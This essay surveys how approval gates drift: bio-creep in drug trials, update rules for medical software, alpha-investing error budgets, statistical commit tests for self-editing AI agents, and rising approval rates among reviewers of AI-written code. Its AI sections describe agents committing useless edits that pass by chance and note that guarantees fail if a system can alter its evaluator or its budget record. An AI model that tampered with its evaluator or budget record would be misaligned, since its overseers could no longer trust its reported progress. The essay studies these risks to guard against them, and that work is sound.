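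Most gates have far fewer cases to learn from than a mail filter. A spam campaign that reaches 100,000 inboxes draws 1,000 reports even if only 1% of recipients respond, and each report is evidence about every copy. The ten-band company approves 300 different changes a week and sees about one harm every 14 weeks. A person can also recognise most spam on sight, but a fault in a program may stay hidden until a rare event triggers it.

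Programmers' adaptation is harder to judge than spammers' because programmers are rarely hostile. A programmer who adds tests to get a lower risk score has probably made the change safer, but one who splits a risky change into five small ones may get a lower score for each without reducing the total risk. To tell which is happening, the company has to check whether changes with the same score still cause harm as often as they used to.

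## When each approval becomes the standard for the next

A gate that compares each case with the last one it approved can become more permissive even if its threshold stays fixed and the people who submit cases behave as before. Suppose a company approves any update that adds at most 1% to its app's current startup time. After 70 approved updates, the app could take twice as long to start.

A gate compares each proposed change with a reference version. Let q₀ be the quality of the first version, q₁, q₂ and so on the quality of later approved versions, and ε the margin, the largest loss in quality the gate accepts. The table shows three possible choices of reference version, assuming the gate measures quality exactly.

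| Reference version | Rule for approving version k | Lowest possible quality after k approvals |
|---|---|---|
| The last approved version | q_k ≥ q_(k−1) − ε | q₀ − kε |
| The first version | q_k ≥ q₀ − ε | q₀ − ε |
| Every approved version | q_k ≥ (the best so far) − ε | The best so far − ε |

All three rules use the same margin, but the first still lets losses add up because each approval removes the previous losses from all later comparisons.

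### Drugs that are not much worse

This problem is called bio-creep, a term from drug trials. Once a disease has an effective treatment, it is often unethical to give patients a placebo, so researchers compare a new drug with the standard one in a non-inferiority trial. The new drug passes if the results rule out that it is less effective than the standard drug by more than a set margin. Accepting a slightly less effective drug can be sensible because it may be safer, cheaper or easier to take.

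Fleming (2007), in *Current issues in non-inferiority trials*, shows how easily a worse drug can pass when the margin is wide. Suppose the standard antibiotic cures 80% of patients, the margin is 15 percentage points and the trial has 300 patients. A new drug can pass with an observed cure rate 5.9 points below the standard's, and a drug that is truly 10 points worse has an 18% chance of passing. With 3,000 patients, that chance would rise to about 90%, because a loss of 10 points is within the margin and a larger trial can show this more reliably.

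Fleming's main example is a series of antifungal drugs for patients with fever and a low white-cell count. The FDA approved the first in the 1970s, based on trials with fewer than 100 patients that gave no reliable evidence of benefit. The second did as well as the first, with a success rate of 49%. The third, voriconazole, succeeded in 23.7% of patients, against 30.1% for the second drug in the same trial. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 12 points worse to 0.1 points worse, so with a margin of 15 points voriconazole would have counted as non-inferior even though the trial showed it was worse. An FDA advisory committee judged the evidence inadequate in 2001. If voriconazole had passed, a fourth drug could have won approval by being not much worse than voriconazole.

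The second drug's success rate was 49% in one trial and 30.1% in the next, but the two trials defined persistent fever differently, so it is hard to add up the losses from one approval to the next. Fleming also points to ear infections, sinusitis and flare-ups of chronic bronchitis. The FDA had approved more than a dozen antibiotics for each of these conditions after generations of non-inferiority trials. Some of these drugs may not help patients, but Fleming has no measurement of a decline in effectiveness.

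Device makers face a similar temptation. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of cardiology trials, found many that compared stents or heart valves from different manufacturers, where the newer device had no clear advantage to justify a loss of efficacy. The margins in these trials often allowed the newer device more than 1.5 times the older one's risk.

### How often the chain fails

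Everson-Stewart and Emerson simulated chains of trials to find out when bio-creep happens (*Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, 2010). Each chain began with a trial of an effective drug against placebo, followed by ten non-inferiority trials. In each of these, a new drug had to keep at least half of the standard drug's estimated benefit. The table shows how many chains approved at least one drug with little or no benefit, in the settings where this happened most.

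| What happens to the patients | Small trials (100 events each) | Large trials (500 events each) |
|---|---|---|
| The drugs work equally well throughout | 6.0% | 1.0% |
| The share of patients who respond falls from 95% to 45% | 16.3% | 10.2% |

The results are fairly reassuring if the standard drug keeps working as well as it did in its own trials. If it doesn't, a new drug can match a standard that has stopped working. Fleming gives the example of an antibiotic tested against vancomycin where many patients carry vancomycin-resistant bacteria. The two drugs could appear equally effective in the trial even though neither works. As the table shows, larger trials help much less with this problem.

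The simulations gave similar results whether researchers compared a new drug with the approved drug that looked best or with the one most likely to let an ineffective drug through. But in both cases, they estimated each drug's benefit by working back through the chain to the original placebo trial, so earlier losses still counted. A gate that compares each new version only with the last approved one does not account for those losses. The original trial also has to be accurate, because chains in which an ineffective drug was later approved tended to start with an overestimate of the first drug's benefit.

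In most of the simulations, the quality of new drugs didn't depend on the current standard, unlike in software, where each version usually builds on the last. Everson-Stewart and Emerson also simulated new drugs that were slightly worse, on average, than the current standard. In one setting with a falling share of responders, this raised the proportion of chains that approved an ineffective drug from zero to 23%.

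Real trials filter out some inferior treatments but let many through. Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, used the margins and sample sizes of 174 trials to calculate the chance that a treatment that passed was less effective than the standard. If 69% of the treatments entering trials were worse, the median chance was 56%. This result depends heavily on the assumed 69%, and it counts even tiny losses of effectiveness.

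Non-inferiority trials are easier to pass when they are sloppy. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10% of patients switch to the other treatment, the two groups become more alike, and the chance of wrongly declaring non-inferiority can rise from 2.5% to as much as 10%. A software company could likewise wrongly conclude that a new version is no worse than the old one if some users in its comparison test saw both.

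Researchers have proposed two ways to keep the standard from slipping. *A victim of its own progress*, on migraine drugs, recommends basing margins at least partly on the older drug's original placebo trials. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design*, on finding the shortest effective course of treatment, proposes testing all the lengths in one trial rather than testing ever shorter courses, each against the last one that passed.

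### Updates to medical software

Bio-creep is more likely with software than with drugs, because companies can change software quickly and often. In 2019, the FDA first proposed reviewing plans for future changes in advance, but it did not specify a rule for deciding which changes pass. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) compared possible rules in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*.

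In the model, the manufacturer proposes a new version at each time point. The gate tests it on patients whose true diagnoses are known and who arrived after the proposal, since the manufacturer may have trained the new version on earlier patients. If the evidence is inconclusive, the gate can test the version again at later time points, up to a maximum waiting time.

The gate judges each version on two measures. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the software detects, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the software clears. A new version is acceptable compared with an old one if

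- neither measure is more than ε lower, and
- at least one measure is higher.

The rule lets a company trade a little sensitivity for some specificity, or the reverse, and such trades are often worthwhile. But a series of them can make both measures worse. Suppose ε is 5 percentage points and both measures start at 80%.

| Version | Sensitivity | Specificity | Acceptable compared with the last version? | Acceptable compared with the first? |
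|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 80% | – | – |
| Second | 77.5% | 81.25% | Yes | Yes |
| Third | 78.75% | 78.75% | Yes | No |

The third version is worse than the first on both measures, although each update passed when compared with the one before it.

Feng and colleagues compared six policies. One approves every proposal, another never changes the first version, a third compares each proposal with the last approved version, and a fourth compares each proposal with the first version only. The other two approve a proposal only if it is acceptable compared with every version approved so far. Both also limit wrong approvals, because a gate that runs many tests will sometimes pass a bad version by chance. One caps the expected number of wrong approvals at 0.2 in any 15 time points, and the other allows more after proven improvements.

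### A manufacturer whose proposals get worse

The first simulation is designed to produce bio-creep. Each proposal is 2.5 points worse than the current version on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that gets worse alternates. A real manufacturer might do something similar without bad intentions, for example by using fewer inputs to make the software cheaper. The simulation has 200 time points, and the table gives averages over 50 runs.

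| Policy | Versions approved, including the first | Final specificity | Final sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never change | 1.0 | 0.787 | 0.788 |
| Compare with the last version | 9.9 | 0.719 | 0.715 |
| Compare with the first version | 2.2 | 0.778 | 0.779 |
| Compare with all, fixed cap on wrong approvals | 2.0 | 0.781 | 0.778 |
| Compare with all, cap that rises after improvements | 1.9 | 0.782 | 0.777 |

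Comparing each update with the previous version led to clear bio-creep. Out of every 1,000 patients with the disease, the final software would miss 285, compared with 212 for the original. It would also raise about 68 more false alarms per 1,000 healthy patients. This loss is well below the theoretical maximum. Nearly nine updates with a margin of 0.05 could have lowered either sensitivity or specificity by up to about 0.44, or both by 0.22 each, but these updates regained some of the lost performance.

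Feng and colleagues excluded the policy of approving everything from these results because it always ended with software whose predictions contained no information. The other policies stayed within about one point of the original. They usually approved one update, which improved one of the two measures and worsened the other, and then rejected later ones.

### The price of each reference version

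The next three simulations include good proposals, and the ranking of the policies changes. In the second, proposals improve for 15 time points and then alternate between ten time points of decline and ten of improvement. In the third, the manufacturer retrains the same kind of model on a growing set of patients. In the fourth, each proposal is 4 points better on both measures than the currently approved version. The table shows sensitivity averaged over each whole simulation, so delaying good updates lowers a policy's figure.

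| Policy | Proposals get worse | Proposals rise and fall | More training data | Large improvements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | Not reported | 0.762 | 0.922 | 0.790 |
| Compare with the last version | 0.761 | 0.791 | 0.840 | 0.771 |
| Compare with the first version | 0.781 | 0.766 | 0.845 | 0.779 |
| Compare with all, fixed cap | 0.784 | 0.787 | 0.825 | 0.753 |
| Compare with all, rising cap | 0.784 | 0.787 | 0.825 | 0.757 |
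| Never change | 0.788 | 0.697 | 0.574 | 0.682 |

Comparing each proposal with the first version prevents performance from falling far below the starting point, but it doesn't protect later improvements when proposals rise and fall in quality. Once the software has improved, almost any proposal is acceptable compared with the original, so the company can lose its earlier gains. This policy approved about 43 versions, and performance rose and fell with the proposals. Final sensitivity was 0.749, while the three policies that compared proposals with later versions ended at about 0.80.

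Comparing each proposal with the last version did best in this simulation. That rule is dangerous when most proposals are slightly worse than the current version, but it preserves large gains and requires less evidence than the two stricter policies.

When most proposals were good, stricter tests mainly caused delay. With more training data, every policy that allowed changes reached a sensitivity of at least 0.95, but the stricter ones took longer to get there. When the improvements were large, no policy made a bad approval, so the stricter tests had no benefit. Comparing proposals with the first version was faster than comparing them with the previous one, because the total gain since the first version grows with each update and becomes easier to prove.

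An owner who doesn't know what the manufacturer will propose, and so can't choose the best policy for it, may prefer to compare each proposal with all approved versions. In the first two simulations, this policy was never far behind the best one and kept both gains and losses under control. It was somewhat slower in the other two.

### When the ranking of versions changes

In the last simulation, performance rose and fell over time, as it might if the patients changed, and every proposal was worse on average than the version already approved. As long as the proposals were unacceptable at every moment, the policy of comparing with all versions rejected almost all of them.

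The protection failed when a proposed version could be better than the current one at some times and worse at others. The gate then approved inferior versions during their good periods. Final sensitivity was 0.633, compared with 0.773 for software that never changed. The guarantee limits wrong approvals only while the evidence gathered before an approval still predicts performance afterwards.

In the journal version of the paper, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2021) added that a company can keep measuring all the versions it has proposed, including those it didn't release, to check that their ranking stays stable. This requires storing old versions and running them on new patients, which is easier for software than for drugs.

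It also requires true diagnoses that don't depend on the software's output. Feng and colleagues exclude software that changes the outcomes it predicts, but they mention a blood test for cancer that could have this problem, because its result can affect what patients and doctors do next. If doctors examine only patients with a positive result, cancers the test missed may remain undiagnosed, and the gate will overestimate the test's sensitivity.

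Even with stable rankings, Feng and colleagues found that their policies couldn't control errors indefinitely without greatly reducing performance. They suggest that human experts do a full review every couple of years, with an automatic policy handling updates in between. A company also may not be able to collect new test data for every minor update. The FDA describes a research project to design a method for safely reusing one central benchmark dataset.

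### An automated researcher that rewrites its baseline

Lucky test results can also distort the baseline against which later changes are judged. *AutoLR* (Zhang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) describes how this can happen in a system that NetEase, a Chinese technology company, uses to improve recommendations in its gaming-community app. AI agents propose a change to the recommendation model, write the code, train the new model and test it on recorded data. If the new model's overall score rises by at least a set amount and no protected measure falls by more than its allowed margin, the system keeps the change and uses the new model as the baseline for the next experiment.

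This gate can drift in two ways. First, any margin allowed on a protected measure resets after each kept change, so ten kept changes could worsen the measure by up to ten times the margin. Zhang and colleagues focus on the second, which they call the KEEP ratchet. Training and testing the same model twice can give slightly different scores, so a useless or harmful change may pass by luck. Later changes then build on it, and the record shows steady progress that may not be real.

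An audit found 1,586 completed evaluations across two recommendation feeds. The system kept 3.8% of the changes in one feed and 5.0% in the other, or about 70 in total. Records of its thresholds are incomplete, so Zhang and colleagues used a gain of 0.001 as a common reference point, which is slightly smaller than the spread of the middle half of all measured gains and losses.

The number of lucky changes among the 70 depends on how much scores vary between runs. If none of the 1,586 changes had any real effect and chance differences had a standard deviation of 0.0005, about 36 changes would still appear to gain at least 0.001. With a standard deviation of 0.0003, fewer than one would. The software could raise its threshold to allow for this variation, but that feature was off, and the company had kept no suitable measurements of the variation. Zhang and colleagues therefore can't estimate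 how many kept changes were mistakes.

The system does seem to find real improvements. All nine launch reviews from the two feeds reported gains in at least one main measure, and eight reported a 1.0% to 1.7% rise in total viewing time. But the surviving records don't link these launches to particular kept changes, so they can't show whether the baseline improved. Engineers choose which of the system's changes to test on users, and people decide which go live for everyone, so Zhang and colleagues think the immediate risk is wasted experiments and misleading results rather than bad releases.

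Zhang and colleagues recommend repeating a successful test under the same conditions before the change becomes the new baseline. If nobody has measured how much scores vary, the system should not update the baseline. It can still save the change for engineers to consider, as it already does with changes whose gains are too small to keep. They have not yet tested these safeguards.

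## Error budgets that past approvals can refill

A company can test every change carefully against a fixed baseline and still approve many useless ones, because each test has some chance of a lucky result and those chances add up. An error budget limits the total risk, but some well-known budgets grow with each approval, so a run of approvals lets later changes pass on weaker evidence.

### Why sound tests go wrong together

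A statistical test of a proposed change produces a p-value, the chance that a useless change would have done at least as well by luck. The gate approves the change if the p-value is at or below a set level, such as 5%. The p-value is the risk score and the level is the threshold, so raising the level makes the gate more permissive.

A company that tests 100 useless changes at a 5% significance level should expect to approve five of them, and it has a 99.4% chance of approving at least one. The share of its approvals that are wrong depends on how many of the changes it tests are real improvements. Suppose 10 of 100 changes are real improvements and the tests detect eight. The company also approves 4.5 of the other 90 on average, so about 36% of its approvals are wrong. If no change is a real improvement, every approval is wrong, as Ramdas, Yang and colleagues (2017) point out in *Online control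 of the false discovery rate with decaying memory*.

The strictest budgets limit the chance of even one wrong approval in the whole series. A company that plans 100 tests can divide 5% by 100 and run each test at 0.05%. If it doesn't know the number in advance, it can use levels that shrink fast enough that their sum never exceeds 5%, an approach statisticians call alpha-spending. For example, test number k can use a level of 5%/(k(k + 1)), which gives 2.5% for the first test, 0.83% for the second and 0.045% for the tenth. But a gate this strict misses many real improvements in a long series.

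A company that makes hundreds of real improvements may not mind also making a few useless changes. It can limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of approvals that are wrong. If the limit is one in 20, every 20 approvals allow one more mistake, so approvals can refill the error budget.

### Alpha-investing

Foster and Stine (2008), in *Alpha-Investing*, turned this idea into a family of procedures. The gate starts with some "alpha-wealth", for instance 0.05, and before each test it sets a level α such that α/(1 − α) does not exceed its current wealth. Rejecting the change reduces the wealth by α/(1 − α), and approving it adds a reward, here 0.05. *Generalized Alpha Investing* (2013) explains that alpha-spending only subtracts from the wealth, whereas alpha-investing sometimes adds to it and therefore detects more real improvements.

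With these amounts, the guarantee is

expected wrong approvals / (expected approvals + 1) ≤ 5%.

The error guarantee holds as long as a useless change has at most a chance α of passing a test at level α, whatever happened in earlier tests. Wrong approvals refill the error budget just as right ones do, because the two can't be distinguished when the approvals are made.

### Piggybacking and alpha-death in ten tests

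Suppose the gate stakes half of its current error budget on each test. A stake of s allows a test at significance level s/(1 + s). Of ten changes, the first four are real improvements and the other six are useless, but one of the useless changes passes by luck.

| Test | Change | Wealth before | Level | Decision | Wealth after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Real improvement | 0.050 | 2.4% | Approve | 0.100 |
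| 2 | Real improvement | 0.100 | 4.8% | Approve | 0.150 |
| 3 | Real improvement | 0.150 | 7.0% | Approve | 0.200 |
| 4 | Real improvement | 0.200 | 9.1% | Approve | 0.250 |
| 5 | Useless | 0.250 | 11.1% | Approve | 0.300 |
| 6 | Useless | 0.300 | 13.0% | Reject | 0.150 |
| 7 | Useless | 0.150 | 7.0% | Reject | 0.075 |
| 8 | Useless | 0.075 | 3.6% | Reject | 0.038 |
| 9 | Useless | 0.038 | 1.8% | Reject | 0.019 |
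| 10 | Useless | 0.019 | 0.9% | Reject | 0.009 |

Ramdas and colleagues call the first problem piggybacking. After four successes, the fifth change can pass on much weaker evidence than the first one needed. If it passes by luck, its approval adds to the error budget and loosens the sixth test further. The chance of approving at least one of six useless changes is 4.8% if they come first, but 21% if they come after four successes.

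The guarantee still holds. If the four real improvements are sure to pass and every later change is useless, the gate will make about 0.26 wrong approvals on average, however long the series runs. The ratio is then 0.26/(4.26 + 1), or 5%. So the gate meets its target over the whole series even though every approval after the fourth is wrong. The step rule had a similar weakness, because it kept average harm on target while marginal harm rose.

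The second problem, alpha-death, is visible at the bottom of the table. Each rejected change halves the wealth, so after ten more useless changes the gate would approve a change only if its p-value were below about 1 in 218,000. A very strong improvement could still pass and restore some wealth, but ordinary improvements would fail. Ramdas and colleagues note that an internet company might find it unacceptable to be told it can run essentially no more tests.

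### Forgetting old successes

They address piggybacking with decaying memory. The company chooses a discount factor δ slightly below 1, and at each new test the gate multiplies the weight of earlier approvals by δ, both in its wealth and in the error rate it tries to control. With δ at 0.99, an approval counts half as much after 69 tests. The starting wealth doesn't fade before the first approval, because piggybacking comes from earnings rather than the initial budget.

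Ramdas and colleagues simulated 2,000 tests in which most of the first 1,000 changes were real improvements and most of the second 1,000 were useless. Under a standard method without decay, the share of recent approvals that were wrong spiked sharply after the switch. Adding decay with δ = 0.99 removed much of the spike, but the gate then detected fewer of the real improvements in the second half.

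In the ten-test example, a δ of 0.99 would change almost nothing, because the successes are recent. A δ of 0.5 would lower the fifth test's level from 11.1% to 2.4%, the same as the first test's. But the wealth would also run out sooner, so if the gate rejected all the useless changes from the fifth onwards, the tenth test would have a level of only 0.002%. Decaying memory therefore reduces piggybacking but can bring alpha-death closer.

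To recover from alpha-death, Ramdas and colleagues propose that the gate stop testing until the weight of its past approvals has faded enough, then start again with its original wealth. If δ is 0.99, an approval's weight falls to a tenth of its original value after about 230 skipped tests. In a simulation where only 1% of changes were real improvements, a gate that had run out of wealth eventually found another improvement if it paused this way, but never did otherwise. A company can also reset the budget every quarter or year.

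*Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series* (2021) describes alpha-death as the biggest practical problem for systems that use such budgets to flag unusual data. It adapts decaying memory so that the system can continue without a pause. Part of each test's level doesn't depend on earlier discoveries, so a long run of tests without a discovery doesn't use up the whole budget.

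These methods control the error rate among recent approvals, not over the gate's lifetime. That suits a monitoring system, where last year's false alarms no longer matter, better than a software company, where a harmful change that the gate approved last year may still be running.

### A betting test for agents that edit themselves

Some AI agents improve themselves by repeatedly editing their own prompts, tools or code. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) argues that most of these systems use a very weak check, keeping an edit if it raises the score on a small set of test problems. A run may apply this rule hundreds of times to the same problems, so many edits pass by luck.

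PACE replaces the rule with a bet. The gate gives the current agent and the edited agent the same problems, and ignores those that both get right or both get wrong. For each remaining problem, w is 1 if only the edited agent is right and 0 if only the current agent is right. The gate starts with a stake E of 1 and after each such problem multiplies it by

1 + λ(2w − 1).

With λ at 0.5, each win multiplies E by 1.5 and each loss halves it. The gate commits the edit (makes it permanent) as soon as E reaches 1/α, which is 20 for an α of 5%. If the problems run out first, the gate rejects the edit.

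Suppose the edited agent wins twice, loses once and then wins eight times in a row. E starts at 1 and becomes 1.5, 2.25, 1.13, 1.69, 2.53, 3.80, 5.70, 8.54, 12.8, 19.2 and 28.8, so the gate commits the edit after the eleventh problem. Without the loss, it would have committed the edit after eight wins.

If the edit makes no difference overall, wins and losses are equally likely, and E stays at 1 on average. E then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, because otherwise its average would be above 1. Since this limit holds for the whole run, the gate can check E after every problem and stop at any point. An ordinary test with a fixed sample size loses its guarantee if the tester checks repeatedly and stops when the results look good.

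The test can miss small improvements. At this bet size, E tends to shrink if the edited agent wins less than 63% of the problems on which the two agents differ. An edit that wins 60% of them is a real improvement but will usually fail. With only 40 problems, each used once, an edit also has to fix at least eight wrong answers to have any chance of passing.

### Chasing noise with small language models

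ZayxShawn tested PACE on three small Qwen2.5 language models that solved school mathematics problems. In each round, another model suggested one edit to the agent's prompt, and the gate judged it on a reused set of 40 problems. ZayxShawn checked each decision on a separate set of 120 problems that the gate never used. An edit counted as a wrong commit if accuracy on the separate set did not rise.

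In one experiment, no large improvement was available, and the agents' answers varied randomly from run to run. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Model size (parameters) | Edits committed by the "any rise" rule | Share of those that were wrong | Effect of those edits on accuracy | Edits committed by PACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.7 | 82% | −4.9 points | 0.3 |
| 1.5 billion | 15.3 | 72% | −3.1 points | 0.3 |
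| 3 billion | 13.3 | 100% | 0.0 points | 0.0 |

The constant editing is the clearest result. The loss of accuracy is less certain, because the middle model lost 3.1 points with a standard deviation of 7.0. The smallest model lost 4.9 points with a standard deviation of 3.0. The largest model lost no accuracy, even though all its edits were useless. Results were similar on a second set of arithmetic problems and on science questions, where the "any rise" rule committed 12 to 16 edits per run.

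In another experiment, ZayxShawn planted a harmful instruction in the prompt, so that removing it would be a large improvement. PACE committed the removal and no other edit in all five runs with each of the two larger models. The "any rise" rule made three or more commits per run on average, of which 30% to 42% were wrong. With the largest model, the rule's average gain was also smaller than PACE's, 54 points against 74, but the rule's gain varied so much between runs that this difference could be chance.

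A simpler paired test with a fixed number of problems did about as well as PACE in both experiments, so most of the benefit seems to come from requiring statistical evidence at all. PACE's advantage is that it can stop early, and in the second experiment it used about 18% fewer evaluations than the "any rise" rule.

PACE's 5% guarantee applies to each candidate edit separately, and PACE doesn't limit the total number of useless edits a run can commit. A run that tested 100 useless edits could commit up to five of them on average. The proof also doesn't cover reusing the same 40 problems in every round. If the edits gradually adapt to those problems, an edit with no general benefit may win more than half of its comparisons. ZayxShawn treats this as a question for experiments.

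ZayxShawn also tried adding a decaying-memory budget across rounds, but that version sometimes missed the planted improvement. With a 1% budget, it missed the improvement in every run, whereas PACE found it at the same setting.

### One budget for the whole series

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses one error budget for the whole series, and approvals never refill it. A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Such proofs are hard to obtain for systems that learn from noisy data, so the paper replaces them with a statistical test.

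The total budget might be 5%, with the kth test getting 5%/(k(k + 1)) under an alpha-spending formula. The count k includes tests that failed, and restarting the program must not reset it. Wu and colleagues prove that the chance of ever committing a change that is not an improvement is then at most 5%, however many changes the system tests. If the measure of quality also stays the same and the system installs only changes that passed, there is at least a 95% chance that the system's quality never falls.

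PACE's bet can be combined with this budget, and the number of wins required grows slowly from one edit to the next. With λ at 0.5, the first edit would need 10 wins in a row to pass, the tenth 19 and the hundredth 31. That is practical with many test problems, but with only 40, the hundredth edit would have to improve most of the answers.

Wu and colleagues' own experiments show modest benefits and clear drawbacks. In one, they simulated 2,000 runs of a program that adjusted its settings for numerical integration over 40 rounds. When the program kept every change that did well on a quick check of eight tasks, 76.5% of runs included a wrong commit. With the overall error budget, none did. But a gate that tested each change at a constant 5% also made no wrong commits, needed fewer comparisons and ended with slightly better settings.

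In another set of simulations, the overall budget reduced the share of runs with a wrong commit from 3.4–4.0% to at most 0.2%. Nearly all the wrong commits it prevented were changes that had no effect, rather than harmful ones. The budget also blocked real improvements. When the largest available improvements were small, the gate committed 0.3 per run instead of 1.3.

The shrinking levels explain part of this loss. A small improvement had a 29% chance of passing at a constant 5% level, but only a 4.6% chance at the tenth test's level and a 1% chance at the fortieth's. Wu and colleagues calculate that no test limited to 512 comparisons could have raised the chance at the tenth test above 14.6%. They also prove that if each test can supply only a limited amount of evidence, in a precise mathematical sense, the gate will almost surely stop approving changes eventually. Their proof doesn't establish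 when approvals will stop, and more evidence per test can prevent this.

The full procedure has had only a short trial on a real learning system. Wu and colleagues trained an image classifier and tested two successive updates, each on 25,000 random draws from a fixed pool of images. The first update raised accuracy by 11.9 points and passed, while the second made almost no difference and failed. A constant level of 5% would have led to the same decisions, so the trial shows that the procedure can run but not that the overall budget helps.

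The guarantee also requires that each test use fresh random draws made after the candidate is fixed, and that the system be unable to alter its evaluator or its record of how much of the budget it has used. Resetting the budget, as Ramdas and colleagues allow, would end the lifetime guarantee unless a separate argument supported it.

### What the JPMorgan architecture leaves open

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) describes an architecture from JPMorgan Chase that builds on the Statistical Gödel Machine. The agent can edit the instructions, step limits and tools around its language model, but not the model itself. A gate runs the current and edited versions on the same tasks and calculates a lower confidence limit for the gain, again at an error level that shrinks so that the total stays within a fixed budget.

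The gate then subtracts an allowance because an edited agent behaves differently and so meets different situations. It approves the edit if the result is no lower than a small negative tolerance. Because the gate compares each edit with the version before it, any nonzero tolerance would let small losses add up, as in bio-creep.

Sengupta proves no new guarantee. Each statistical component has a published proof, but those proofs assume that the tasks and the evaluation don't depend on the agent. It is an open question whether the combined gate remains safe when the agent proposes its own edits. The allowance also requires a known limit on how much edits can change the agent's situations.

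The experiments don't help answer this question, because Sengupta left this gate out of the live tests to save time. With the rest of the architecture, one strong model solved 28 of 52 programming tasks, compared with 24 without it, and another solved 34, compared with 29. Each figure comes from a single run.

An error budget also can't make up for a system that has become too flexible to learn from its data. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) describes an agent that separates points into two classes with a polynomial curve and raises the polynomial's degree whenever its own measure of success improves. A polynomial of degree 99 can match any labels, even random ones, on 100 different points, so a perfect fit would be no evidence that the agent can classify new points correctly.

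Wang and colleagues prove that a self-modifying agent keeps a general guarantee of learning only if the flexibility of all the models it could reach is limited. They propose two gates: one requires a minimum gain on independent validation data, and the other caps flexibility according to the amount of training data.

### Learning how optimistic to be

The methods described so far fix the budget's spending rule in advance. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) describes a method that chooses the rule based on results. Feng, who also led the earlier simulations of medical software, calls it "learning to approve". This tuner can become more optimistic, so it could in principle drift, but it has a safe option that limits the damage.

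In each period, a manufacturer proposes a new version of a medical prediction model. The gate can use any version proposed so far, use a mixture of them, or abstain, for instance by referring the patient to a doctor. Abstaining incurs a fixed loss c. Several approval strategies run side by side. The strictest always abstains, the most permissive approves each new version almost immediately, and the others require different amounts of evidence.

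All strategies start with equal weight. After each period, the tuner multiplies a strategy's weight by

e^(−r × loss),

where the loss is the strategy's average loss in that period and r is a learning rate. It then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. Strategies with good results gain influence over which version the gate uses.

Feng proves that the average loss, including the cost of abstaining, can be kept at or below c + ε, where ε is a margin chosen in advance. The cautious strategy always loses exactly c, so if the other strategies do worse, the weights shift towards abstaining. The gate also excludes any version whose estimated loss is too far above c. The proof assumes that the patient population changes only by a limited amount per period. The margin can be wide. It was 60% of c in Feng's simulations, so with c at 0.1 the guarantee would allow an average loss of 0.16.

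The simulations covered four situations, and the best fixed strategy varied among them. Repeated statistical tests worked well when the population was stable but badly when it shifted after each approval. The version of Feng's method that chose among 12 strategies matched or beat the best of four fixed strategies in every situation. It learned to abstain more when approved versions kept failing and less when conditions were stable.

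Feng also used ten years of intensive-care records to simulate quarterly updates to a model that predicts deaths in hospital. Without updates, the model's loss rose from 0.08 to 0.10. The tuner moved steadily towards approving every update immediately and kept the average loss at about 0.08. Immediate approval from the start would have done slightly better, at 0.075. Here the loosening was justified, because complete outcomes showed the updates were good.

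The bound depends on those complete outcomes. Suppose abstaining has a loss of 0.1 and an optimistic strategy has a true loss of 0.3. With r at 1.6, about the rate Feng used in the simulations, the optimistic strategy's weight relative to abstaining falls by 27% each period and soon becomes negligible. Now suppose the hospital records the full loss from abstaining but only a quarter of the loss from the optimistic strategy. That strategy appears to lose 0.075, which is less than the loss from abstaining, so its relative weight rises by 4% each period. After 50 periods it has about seven times the weight of abstaining. If these are the only two strategies, the true loss by then is about 0.28, far above the guaranteed average of 0.16.

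Feng's method also needs outcomes for versions that the gate didn't use. A hospital can get these by running every version on the same patients, but a company that reviews code changes has no outcomes for the changes it rejected. It therefore couldn't score a more optimistic strategy on the changes that only that strategy would have approved.

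## Human reviewers who approve more and check less

The tuners described so far move a threshold by a written rule. A human reviewer also has a threshold, but it is unwritten and can shift with experience without anyone deciding to change it. The most detailed evidence comes from programmers who review code written by AI agents.

### Four hundred reviewers of AI-written code

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied how people on GitHub reviewed pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared code project, written by agents such as GitHub Copilot, Devin and OpenAI's Codex. From a public data set with 2,494 reviewers, it selected the 400 who had each reviewed at least ten such pull requests. They wrote 11,429 reviews over about seven months in 2025. A review can approve a change, ask for corrections or only comment, so the approval rates below are the share of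 reviews that approved a change, not the share of pull requests that the projects accepted.

| | First tenth of a reviewer's reviews | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approve the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that ask for corrections | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on particular lines of code, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of such comments, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Approvals rose by 14.5 percentage points and line comments fell by 22%. The rise in approvals may overstate how much a typical reviewer changed, because the paper is unclear about how the reviews were divided into tenths. If the researchers ranked all reviews by how many the same person had already written, the last tenth contains only the work of the busiest reviewers, who may always have approved more. Comparing the earlier and later parts of each person's reviews avoids this problem, and in that comparison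 the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. About 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving and 20% didn't change.

The rise was clearest for Copilot, at 9.1 points. The changes for Devin, Codex and Cursor ranged from a 3.8-point rise to a 1.4-point fall, and each could be due to chance.

The approval rate rose only for agents' changes. Yu and colleagues also collected reviews of 6,618 pull requests that people had written for the same projects. In January 2025, the approval rate was 37.8% for human-written changes and 30.7% for agents' changes. By June, the rate for human-written changes had fallen to 29.1%, and the rate for agents' changes was about 10 points higher. These are monthly averages, and too few reviewers had enough reviews in both periods to compare individual reviewers over time. The rates could also have changed because programmers gave their easy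 changes to agents and kept the hard ones.

### Trust, workload or habit

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations: reviewers learned to trust the agents for good reason, they had too much to review, or they stopped looking closely out of habit.

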